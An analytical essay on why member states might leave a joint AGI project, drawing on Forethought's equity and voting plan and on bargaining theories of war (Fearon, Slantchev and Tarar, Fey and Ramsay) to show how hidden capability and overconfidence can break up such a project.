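# Overconfidence and Hidden AI Capability as Reasons for States to Leave a Joint AGI Project

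## What a joint AGI project offers its members and why one might leave

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. In a joint AGI project, several states pool resources to build AGI and share control of it and its benefits. States have run large technical ventures together before, including CERN in particle physics, Airbus in aircraft and Intelsat in satellite communications. The partners share the costs, and each has a say in decisions. But the first state to build AGI might gain a lead that the others could never close, so every member always has a reason to ask whether it would do better alone.

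People disagree about what counts as AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each chose their own definition, though most had in mind a system that works at or above human level across many kinds of task and with some autonomy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with an unusually concrete plan for a joint project, sets a higher bar. The AI must also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and if necessary an expert committee would rule on whether a system qualified. Two governments that define AGI differently can look at the same models and disagree about how far off it is, even if neither has misjudged the other.

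### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation, named its plan for a joint AGI project after the body that set up the first global satellite communications network. Five of the plan's nine founding members are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join. China could join later as a non-founding member, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse it as a founder.

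The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier (the most capable) models. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and profits would be shared in proportion to investment.

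Votes follow equity too, except that companies and individuals get none. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Without the United States, the votes add up to at most 48%, so nobody can pass a major decision against it. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%, just enough to pass one. The founder requirement gives the smaller founders real leverage, because any four of the nine can block a major decision. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix contains only the vote requirement, under which the eight together could not block a decision backed by the United States and every other shareholder. The overview to Forethought's *The International AGI Project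 Series* (2026) says the aim of this arrangement is to give other countries influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest, because it would hardly accept anything else.

In a joint project, the United States would get help with funding, foreign researchers who might otherwise be unwilling to work towards American dominance, and priority access to advanced chips. The other founders would get a share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips and some influence over how the technology develops. Forethought thinks that otherwise the United States would build AGI without them, which at worst would leave them totally disempowered.

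Members would also give up the freedom to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. To train a model above it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improve. A member that starts a larger run without approval has in effect left the project if it does so openly, but is cheating while still a member if it does so in secret.

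The project would have several safeguards against one member taking everything. Forethought is concerned about the United States, which might seize the project's data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), give each founder a part, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree to decrypt them.

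These devices protect a finished system but do much less about a member that leaves two years before it is finished, taking its researchers and everything they have learned. A kill switch in a project data centre has no effect on a private data centre. The draft treaty contains no withdrawal clause, so the main deterrent to leaving is the loss of good standing, which would shut the leaver out of AI-related trade. That would hurt New Zealand badly and the United States less, but the other members could still put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, and Forethought lists closed markets and a ban on citizens working for American AI projects as further threats.

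The Forethought note is work in progress from a line of research since set aside, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It is useful here as a worked example because it includes percentages.

### A version without the leading power

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a group centred on Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. By the memo's estimate, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute (the chips and computing time for training and running models), China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025 that meant roughly 1,079,000 top-end chips in the United States, 231,000 in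 China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster behind it will cost over $20 billion. They warn that their method for estimating these figures has significant limitations. They conclude that hardly any bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone, and that any that could would need something close to wartime mobilisation. They argue that these countries could sustain one together, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leaders.

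If that is right, a bridge power has little to gain from trying to build AGI alone, and such a partnership should hold together better than one that includes the United States. To show that the partnership need not match American spending, Abecassis and colleagues point in their memo to DeepSeek and Mistral, a Chinese and a French developer that came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. But a French finance minister could take the same example as proof that France does not need partners.

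### What a member compares

Exit means a member's decision to leave the joint project and build AGI alone. It does not include leaving to buy American models or declining to join at all, as Britain in effect did in 1941 when it responded coolly to an American offer of joint atomic work.

Whether exit looks attractive depends on two quantities. The solo chance, written *p*, is the probability that a state would reach AGI before everyone else if it left. The harm from exit, written *c*, includes duplicated spending, delay, and added danger if both sides hurry, and it falls on both the leaver and the remaining members. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, regards the added danger as the central problem because rivalry already pushes developers to cut corners on safety and security.

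A member leaves if it expects to get more from going alone, after costs, than from staying. Under Forethought's numbers, one founder holds 52% and the other eight hold just under 2% each on average. If the government with 52% cared only about its share of the prize, it would need to think itself more likely than not to win alone before it left. For one of the smaller founders, a 5% chance of winning alone would already be worth more than its share. It stays because of the cost of leaving and the benefits that equity does not measure, such as chips and a vote on deployment.

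A member can look up its share in the treaty, but it has to estimate *p*. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no past races to base the estimate on, and *p* depends on rivals who hide their work. Each government therefore makes the comparison using its own belief about *p*. If that belief is wrong, a government can reason well and still leave a project that it should have stayed in.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how one such belief can change a state's decision. The choice there is whether to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, during a race for it, but the same reasoning applies to leaving a joint project. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally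 bad, it will build. If it then lowers its estimate for China to 5%, it will hold back, even if China's programme is exactly the same.

A state's decision to stay also depends on whether it expects the other side to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the side it abandons gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above one in nine. This threshold is low because a lone defector gets much less than 10, which reflects the assumption that a race is very dangerous. A government convinced that it would win a race safely would expect more than 2 from defecting alone.

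### Three ways to get it wrong

The belief behind an exit can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A state may not know how many chips its rivals have set aside for training, what their algorithms can do, or how good their internal models are (models that a developer uses itself but has not released). These facts are private information, meaning that each state knows them only about its own programme. A member that judges its rivals by their released models may think it is level with one that is actually a year ahead. A member can also overrate its rivals and so stay in the project on poor terms.

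Alternatively, the other members may lack facts about the state. Suppose its scientists have found a much cheaper way to train models and have told nobody outside the government. Its own estimate of *p* may be accurate. The other members see only a middling programme and offer it a middling share, so it leaves, although they would have offered more to keep it had they known. Their ignorance also makes the state's future harder to predict, because how hard they race after the split depends on how strong they think it is.

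Finally, a state may misread the facts it has. An overconfident state does this systematically, rating its chances higher than its own evidence warrants. A programme director who has promised AGI in three years and a minister who wants to believe it can overestimate *p* even when their files are complete and accurate. Seeing the rival's files may not change their estimate much.

In the RAND collection, Kreps places the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are deeply unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and can easily miscalculate for lack of facts. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. His point applies equally to leaders who have the facts but misjudge them. Both write about rivalry and attack between powers such as the United States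 and China. Members of a joint project would know more about one another than such rivals do, at least about their shared work, but less than they would like about what each does at home.

### No such project exists yet

As of 5 December 2026, no group of states has a joint AGI project. The nearest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative, an open, non-profit research lab. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched it on 2 December with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The private founding partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours of public computing a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly 1% of the American total in the Oxford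 memo, if the chips are comparable. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* adds that the lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

The European lab's founders present it as a home for open science and a source of new European companies. A project like the one Forethought describes would guard its models and forbid its members to compete with it. A member can keep using open results after it leaves, so even a departure from the European lab would be weak evidence about exit from a closed project to build AGI.

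Other recent agreements are less like a joint AGI project. In July, 29 countries signed up to a World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026), which China describes as a forum for cooperation and governance. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) concerns cooperation on safe development and adoption. McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026) reported in October that Canada had decided to join Europe's supercomputer programme, which is a small step towards pooled computing.

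No state is known to have joined a joint AGI project, let alone left one, so all the evidence on why a member might leave is indirect. It comes from the theory of bargaining and war, experiments on how people judge their own chances, past weapons programmes and mathematical models of AI races. How well each applies depends on how closely its setting resembles the one above, in which a few governments seek a prize that may be impossible to share once someone has it, and none of them can measure its chance of succeeding alone.

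## How hidden strength leads to a refused offer

Every member of a joint project loses something in a break-up, so they would all do better to agree on shares that match their chances in a race than to run the race. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) raised the same puzzle about war. Many scholars had explained why a state might expect to gain from a war, but Fearon asked why two states that both know fighting harms them fail to find a settlement they would both prefer.

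He found two convincing answers for states that reason well. A state may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or it may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain later. Hidden AI capability is mainly a problem of private information, though the commitment problem makes it worse.

### When a deal exists

Fearon's simplest example has two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and will accept no less, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

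Suppose the joint project is worth 1 and one member bargains with all the others, treated as a single party. If the member leaves, it reaches AGI first with probability *p*, and otherwise the others do. The harm from exit, *c*, falls partly on the member (cD) and partly on the others (cS). Leaving is worth *p* − cD to the member, so it accepts a share of at least that much. The others would give up as much as *p* + cS to keep it. If both sides know that *p* is 0.5 and that each would lose 0.1 if the member left, both would accept any share for the member from 0.4 to 0.6.

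In practice, each side can only estimate *p*. Suppose the member puts its solo chance at 0.50, the others put it at 0.35, and each side's costs are 0.1. The member will accept no less than 0.40 and the others will offer up to 0.45, so a deal is possible. If the others' estimate is 0.25, they will offer at most 0.35, which the member will refuse. A deal exists only if the member's estimate exceeds the others' by no more than the two sides' combined costs, cD + cS, which are 0.2 here.

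Some disagreement is therefore harmless. Fearon describes the danger as a case where the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. But in the example where a deal is still possible, the member puts its chance at 0.50 and the others put theirs at 0.65, for a total of 1.15. A deal becomes impossible only when the total exceeds 1.20.

These costs are measured as fractions of the prize's value. If AGI is worth even $1 trillion to a government, a $20 billion computing cluster costs it only 0.02, so avoiding duplicated spending gives it little reason to stay in a joint project. A cost as high as 0.1 would have to come mostly from added danger, delay or lost access to chips, and a government that thinks it can race safely will not count the danger.

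A member may also refuse an offer because it doubts that the promise will be kept, which is the commitment problem. If it is promised 45% of an AGI that runs in another country's data centres but expects to receive only four-fifths of that, the share is worth 0.36 to it, and it leaves even though the full 0.45 would have been enough. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms, private information and the commitment problem, to the race for superintelligence and rates the second as the larger danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) combines the two: one state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to override another's sovereignty, and the other state can only guess. A member's partners may therefore have to guess at its intentions as well as its strength.

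An advantage to moving first also narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on agreements to limit AI development, assumes that the first side to defect gains some chance of winning, while both sides lose the agreement's safety. Suppose that the member's chance rises by 0.05 if it leaves first and falls by 0.05 if the others expel it first. By Fearon's formula for first strikes, the member now wants a share of at least 0.45, but the others, who could expel it first, will offer at most 0.40. The estimates of 0.50 and 0.35, which left room for a deal before, no longer do.

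### Three members

Suppose the project has three members, a break-up would send all three racing separately, and exactly one of them would win. Accurate estimates of their solo chances then sum to one. If those chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each member would lose 0.1 by racing, the members need shares of at least 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to stay. These add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. Whatever the numbers, the members together need one minus their combined losses from racing, so a deal is always possible when their estimates are accurate. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, reaches the same result for three fully informed states dividing a good.

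If each of the three members overrates its chance by 0.1, their demands add up to exactly 1.0. Any further optimism ends the project, even though no member is far wrong. If instead one member overrates its chance by 0.3 and the other two judge theirs correctly, the two can still keep it in the project, but only by giving it everything they gain from staying together.

The assumption that the chances sum to one affects whether a deal is possible. When one member leaves and the others stay pooled, the leaver faces a stronger rival than it would in a general break-up, so the three solo chances probably sum to less than one, which makes a deal easier. But a leaver also takes the project's research home, which raises its chance. If each of the three would have a 45% chance as the only one to leave, each needs a share of 0.35, or 1.05 in all. No division can then satisfy everyone, even though nobody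 has made a mistake.

Members of a joint project can split equity, but some decisions, such as when to deploy a model, apply to all of them. Gallop shows that three states with different preferred policies may have no compromise that all of them prefer to fighting, even with full information. For example, three equally strong states might prefer policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale. If the third state stays out, the state at 0 can fight the middle one and expect an average policy of 0.25, and the state at 1 can do the same and expect 0.75. No policy satisfies both unless their costs of fighting total at least 0.5. Gallop ran the model on 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences, and about 1% ended in war.

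This result applies only loosely to AGI, because a state that leaves to build it alone races every other member and cannot choose to race only the middle one. If a break-up always means a race among all three, a policy at the average of what the race would produce is at least as good for each of them as racing, even ignoring the costs of the race.

### An offer to a member of unknown strength

The members can fail to reach a deal even when one exists. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives a small model of how this happens, which translates easily to a joint project. A member is unhappy with its share. The others make it one final offer, and if it refuses, the project breaks up. The member is either strong, with a solo chance of ph, or weak, with a solo chance of pw. It knows which it is, but the others know only that it is strong with probability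 *q*.

Suppose a strong member has a 0.5 chance of winning the race after a break-up, a weak member has a 0.2 chance, and each side loses 0.1 if the project breaks up. A strong member accepts 0.4 or more, and a weak member accepts 0.1 or more, so the others have no reason to offer any amount except 0.4 or 0.1. If they offer 0.4, the member stays whatever its type, and they keep 0.6. If they offer 0.1, a weak member stays and they keep 0.9, but a strong member leaves. The others then have a 0.5 chance of winning the race and lose 0.1 from the break-up, which leaves them an expected value of 0.4.

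So the low offer gains the others 0.3 if the member is weak and loses them 0.2 if it is strong. It pays whenever 0.3 × (1 − *q*) is more than 0.2 × *q*, which means whenever *q* is below 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar give the general threshold as

*k* = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS).

The numerator is what the others save when the low offer works. The denominator is that saving plus what the two sides together lose when the low offer fails. The others make the generous offer only if *q* is above *k*.

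Suppose they think the member is equally likely to be strong or weak. Their average estimate of its solo chance is then 0.35. By the condition for a deal, they would rather give the member 0.45 than see the project end, and a strong member would stay for 0.40. They still offer only 0.1. Though wasteful for the group, the low offer is sensible from their point of view because it is worth 0.65 to them on average, compared with 0.60 for the generous one. For that extra 0.05, they accept a 50% chance of losing the project.

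The risk of a breakup is greatest when the others are nearly convinced. If they put the chance of strength at 10%, they make the low offer and the project breaks up one time in ten. At 59% they still make the low offer, and the project breaks up more often than not. At 61% they make the high offer and the risk disappears. A little more evidence of strength can therefore save a project or make no difference, depending on which side of *k* the others started.

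What the others know about the possible range matters too:

| Solo chance if strong / weak | Cost to each side | Generous offer | Low offer | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.43 |

Narrowing the gap between the two types, from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3, lowers *k* to one third. The others can now save only 0.1 by guessing that the member is weak, so they make the generous offer at a much lower probability that the member is strong. Evidence that rules out the extremes can therefore be enough to prevent a refusal, even if the others still do not know which type they face. In this example, it lowers *k* more than doubling the loss from a break-up does.

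In this model, the member that leaves judges its own strength correctly. Its solo chance is 0.5, so the offer of 0.1 is too low and leaving is the correct choice. The other members underestimate it, although they reason properly from what they know. Advising the leaver to be more modest would only lead it to accept too little, so the remedy is for the others to learn more about its strength.

A weak member that overconfidently believes it is strong also refuses 0.1, and the others cannot tell its refusal from a strong member's. Fearon attributes conflicting estimates partly to this kind of emotional bias, but he sets it aside to ask whether states can fail to reach a deal without it. It is also disputed whether states that reason well could keep disagreeing once each sees that the other is ready to leave. Neither point changes how the offer is calculated.

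The assumption of a single final offer is more questionable, because members of a real project would keep negotiating. But if the others raised their offer after a refusal, a weak member would also refuse the first offer and wait for the better one. Gallop reports mixed results from models with counteroffers. In one, states learn enough from the exchange to avoid war, while in another they can end up fighting even when fully informed. A joint project with a standing council probably has a better chance of getting through several rounds of offers than two armies at a border. However, it needs a way to renegotiate the shares. If a treaty fixes them permanently, nobody can make the generous offer, even when everyone agrees that the member is strong.

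A member may also refuse an offer because the others misjudge how much it minds the harm of leaving. Fearon notes that two states can fully agree about relative power and still fight if one misjudges how much the other minds the harm of fighting. Suppose everyone agrees that the member's solo chance is 0.5, but the others don't know whether it counts the harm of leaving as 0.1 or 0.3. It needs an offer of at least 0.4 to stay in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If the others count their own harm as 0.1, they offer 0.2 whenever they think the lower figure is less than 50% likely, and a member with the lower figure leaves. For AGI, much of that figure is a government's own judgement of how dangerous a race would be, which no test of its models can reveal.

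The model explains how hidden strength can break up a project, but it does not predict which projects will break up. *War Is in the Error Term* raises this objection to the whole theory. States that are uncertain about each other sometimes fight but often stay at peace, so uncertainty alone cannot distinguish the disputes that end in war from the rest. In the example above, with *q* at 0.5, the others hold the same belief and make the same offer every time, yet half of the projects survive. An outside observer could predict which half only by knowing the member's type, which the others do not know.

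### Why saying so does not help

A strong member can't convince the others of its strength just by announcing it, because a weak member would make the same announcement to get 0.4 instead of 0.1. Fearon proves a version of this for war. If a side gives up nothing by making an announcement, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, unless it is choosing among its demands at random.

Fearon's example is July 1914. Germany had backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and on 21 July Russia's foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia would say such things whether or not it meant to fight, so the warning had little effect on them.

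To be believed, a member has to do something that a weak member would not. Spending money does not work if both types can spend it equally easily, because a weak member would spend up to 0.3 to pass for strong. Fearon argues that states therefore turn to actions that carry a real risk of war, such as mobilising troops, since a state that is ready to fight has less to fear from them. The same holds for break-ups. In the example, a break-up leaves a strong member with 0.4 and a weak one with 0.1, so the strong member has less to lose by risking one.

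A member of a joint AGI project would have difficulty proving that it can build AGI alone. The obvious and most convincing way is to start a very large training run at home, but Forethought's draft treaty allows such a run only with the project's approval and oversight. The member would therefore have to either break the rules or open its work to the partners it is bargaining with.

### Why a strong member may keep its proof to itself

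One side can sometimes prove its strength without losing much. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, tells how a Confederate army surrounded the town of Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862 and demanded that the Union garrison surrender. Its commander, John Wilder, had heard such claims before and wanted to see for himself. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines, where Wilder counted the guns, concluded that his position was hopeless and surrendered without another battle. The Confederates lost almost nothing by showing him their guns, because he could do nothing useful with what he had seen.

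A member whose strength lies in a huge stock of chips can show the others its data centres at little risk, because they cannot copy them in a month. A member whose strength lies in a new training method risks much more, because a convincing demonstration may show the others where to look for it. Lindsey finds the same worry in 1945, when American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They decided against a demonstration partly because Japan could have moved American prisoners near likely targets or massed fighters against the bombers.

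Suppose a member has a solo chance of 0.5 as long as nobody else knows its method, and 0.35 once they do. Each side would again lose 0.1 from a break-up. If the member proves its strength, the two sides can agree to give it any share from 0.25 to 0.45, and an even split of the gains gives it 0.35. It can expect 0.4 if it leaves without revealing its method, so it does. When the gains are split evenly and both sides would lose the same amount from a break-up, a member prefers to keep its secret whenever disclosure would cut its solo chance by more than that amount. Here disclosure would cut it by 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 lost from a break-up.

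Lindsey's own model concerns surprise on the battlefield, where an opponent who does not know the plan of attack may defend the wrong place. It has two results that the simpler model lacks. First, weak states sometimes fight too, because an opponent that overestimates them wastes resources guarding against attacks they cannot make, so a state that leaves a project is not necessarily strong. Second, war is very unlikely when surprise is worth a great deal, because the uninformed side makes a generous offer to be safe, and when it is worth almost nothing, because the informed side gives up its secret and bargains. If this carries over to AI, research secrets of moderate value are the most likely to break up a project. The model may carry over poorly, since rivals copy a good AI method more often than they guard against it, though they could still waste a year pursuing an approach that a member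 only pretended to have.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's most detailed example of hidden strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia had refused to make real concessions to a country that it thought too weak to fight. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and a better idea of what a decade of reform had done for its own army. It could not convey this to Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

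Japan won that war, so it had not been overrating itself when it gave up on bargaining. China faced a similar choice in the autumn of 1950, when American commanders were deciding whether to push on into North Korea. *Feigning Weakness*, by Slantchev, describes how China hid the entry of its troops. This gained it surprise, but it gave up its best chance of convincing the Americans that it would fight. Both cases involve armies, and a research programme has no exact equivalent of a surprise attack. The closest is a head start that rivals do not know about.

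Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* that states may themselves create uncertainty about their strength. Their two states start with no private information, and each invests in military capacity before they bargain. Across a large class of models, each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about exactly how much capacity it has, even though this risks war. The same logic might apply to a joint project. If the others were sure that a member had built a secret AI programme and paid that member accordingly, it could save money by not building one, since they could not see the difference. If they were sure that it had built nothing and paid it little, it would gain by building one. Neither belief can last, so the others are left unsure.

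This result depends on states being able to hide their strength. Lindsey notes that when Meirowitz and Sartori let states reveal their capacity perfectly, the outcome is peaceful. In the collection on the AGI race, Kreps explains why no state wants to be the first to disclose its capabilities. AI has no equivalent of missiles to count, and a developer can copy, conceal or selectively disclose its code. A state that opens up when another does not may be at a disadvantage. Better AI is unlikely to solve the problem by default, since even a very capable analyst has to work with what the member chooses to show. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that such bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives rather than from any lack of ability.

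Secrecy can also hurt the member that keeps it. Debs and Monteiro find in *Known Unknowns* that peace holds when states can see each other's military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. When they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The partners in an AGI project could reason the same way about a member that will not open its data centres. They might cut off its chip supply on suspicion alone, and so drive out a member that had no secret programme and no plan to leave.

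## Whether rational states can stay optimistic when partners disagree

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two countries hold conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. Each expects to get more by force than the other will concede, so no peaceful deal satisfies both. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and it can prevent a deal even when one side thinks it would probably lose. For example, a member of a joint project might put its chance of winning alone at 40% while its partners put theirs at 85%. If each side would lose a tenth of the value at stake in a break-up, the member would accept no less than 30% of that value and the partners no less than 75%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot agree.

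When two partners disagree about their odds in a race, at least one must be wrong, and each can see that the other disagrees. A government learns something about how strong its partners think they are when they would rather race than raise its share. If it took this into account, it might lower its estimate of its own odds, and the disagreement might shrink until a deal became possible. If this always happened, private information alone could not produce mutual optimism, and a state would leave over disputed odds only because of overconfidence or some other error.

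### What a rival's willingness reveals

Fey and Ramsay make this argument with a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number gains 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a fee of less than one sixth. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6 if she considered only her own die, and so would Bob. But her choice matters only if Bob agrees to play, which means he has at least a 4. If she has a 4, she can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, so if he is willing to play he has a 5 or a 6, and Alice should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

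The same reasoning rules out war, under certain assumptions, when secret reports on troops or training methods take the place of the dice. The first assumption is that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that otherwise they get the negotiated settlement. The second is that the two sides have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The third is that both sides know when war is about to happen. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and Fey and Ramsay prove that no equilibrium under these assumptions includes war.

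The proof averages over all the circumstances in which the two sides would fight. Across these, their average chances of winning add up to one, and so do their average shares in a settlement. Since fighting causes losses, they cannot both do better by fighting than by settling. Even leaders who ignore unpleasant news, or who fail to notice what an absence of news implies, do not fight in this model.

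Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and they do not claim that real crises satisfy them. The dice game is still useful to a government considering leaving a joint project. If its partners know a lot about AI and are willing to let it leave, the government should consider what information they might have that it lacks.

### Nobody can veto an exit

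Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can impose peace. In their counterexample, each side expects 0.25 from a war, and the settlement on offer gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first side can prevent war just by choosing the settlement. Both sides know everything, so the peace doesn't depend on what they infer from each other. The equivalent in a joint project would be a rule that lets the other members refuse Japan's withdrawal and keep it in the project on its existing share.

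Fey and Ramsay also argue that if two states have a hotline and know they are about to fight after one refuses an offer, at least one will want to call with a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this gives too much power to the side that prefers the status quo. If that side can prevent a war just by reopening talks, it can keep reopening them forever and never concede anything.

They also show that a refusal need not end the other side's optimism. Suppose a member's solo chance is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and each side again loses 0.1 from a break-up. The others think there is a one-third chance that it is 0.5 and a 30% chance that it is 0.75. If they expect to make only one offer, their best choice is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. If the member refuses, they learn that it is not the weakest type and raise the probability of the strongest type to 47%. If they can then make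 a final offer, offering 0.4 is still better for them on average than offering the 0.65 that the strongest type needs. The strongest type would refuse 0.4, so the project can still break up even though the others learned from the first refusal.

Bluffing weakens the inference further. In a dice game where only a player with a good roll wants to play, willingness to play is informative. A threat to leave a project is less informative, because a weak member may also make one in the hope of winning better terms.

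Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, adds that a state may want to fight without expecting to win, because it cares a great deal about what is at stake. Its rival then cannot tell whether it has favourable military information or strong resolve, and can rationally remain optimistic. Debs finds this pattern in July 1914, when Russian officials arguably lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war. Germany's leaders had little reason to read Russia's mobilisation as a sign of strength, and they welcomed it because it justified their own plans.

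The same ambiguity would be common in a joint AGI project. A government might leave because it has a better training method, or because its voters will not accept American control of the most important technology in the world. Suppose its partners think there is a 30% chance that it is strong. They also think a strong member would certainly leave, while a weak one would leave half the time for reasons of sovereignty. If the government then announces that it is leaving, they should raise their estimate only to 46%. If weak members never left, they should raise it to 100%.

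### One optimistic side is enough

Any member can leave without the others' consent, so a model in which either side can start a war fits exit better than one in which both must agree to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2011) study such a model in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. The peaceful settlement has fixed terms, as a treaty that sets shares would, and it holds only if neither side chooses war. A side is optimistic if, given its own information, it expects war to be worth more than the settlement.

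In their main example, the settlement gives each side 0.5, and there is a new weapon whose value nobody has yet proved. Each side is equally likely to be able to attack with it, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither. Each side knows its own situation but not the other's. The table gives a side's chance of winning against each possible opponent and on average.

| Own ability | Against attack | Against defence | Against neither | Average over all three | Average if the other side stays peaceful |
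|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

A side's choice between war and the settlement matters only if the other side stays peaceful, because if the other side starts a war, there will be a war regardless. Each side should therefore decide as if it already knew the other would stay peaceful, rather than by averaging over all three opponents. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, a side with the attack or the defence that used this average would expect about 0.52 from war and prefer it to the settlement.

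The reasoning resembles the winner's curse in auctions. A bidder wins when the others have bid less, which suggests they think the object is worth less, so a sensible bidder allows for this before bidding. In the example, only sides with the attack start wars, so a peaceful opponent has either the defence or neither ability. Against these two kinds of opponent, a side with the defence wins only half the time, and war is worth 0.45 to it, so it keeps the peace. A side with the attack wins 60% of the time, so it fights with more confidence than before.

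Five of the nine equally likely pairings end in war. In two of those five, the side with neither ability was pessimistic from the start. When both sides have only the defence, both are optimistic and neither fights. Mutual optimism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this example.

Fey and Ramsay also prove two general results for settlements with fixed terms, excluding strategies that involve choosing at random. First, if either side could turn out to be optimistic, every equilibrium carries some risk of war, and if neither could, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Second, no equilibrium confines war to cases of mutual optimism. They compare war to the light in an office that two students share. The light is often on when both are in, but either could have switched it on alone.

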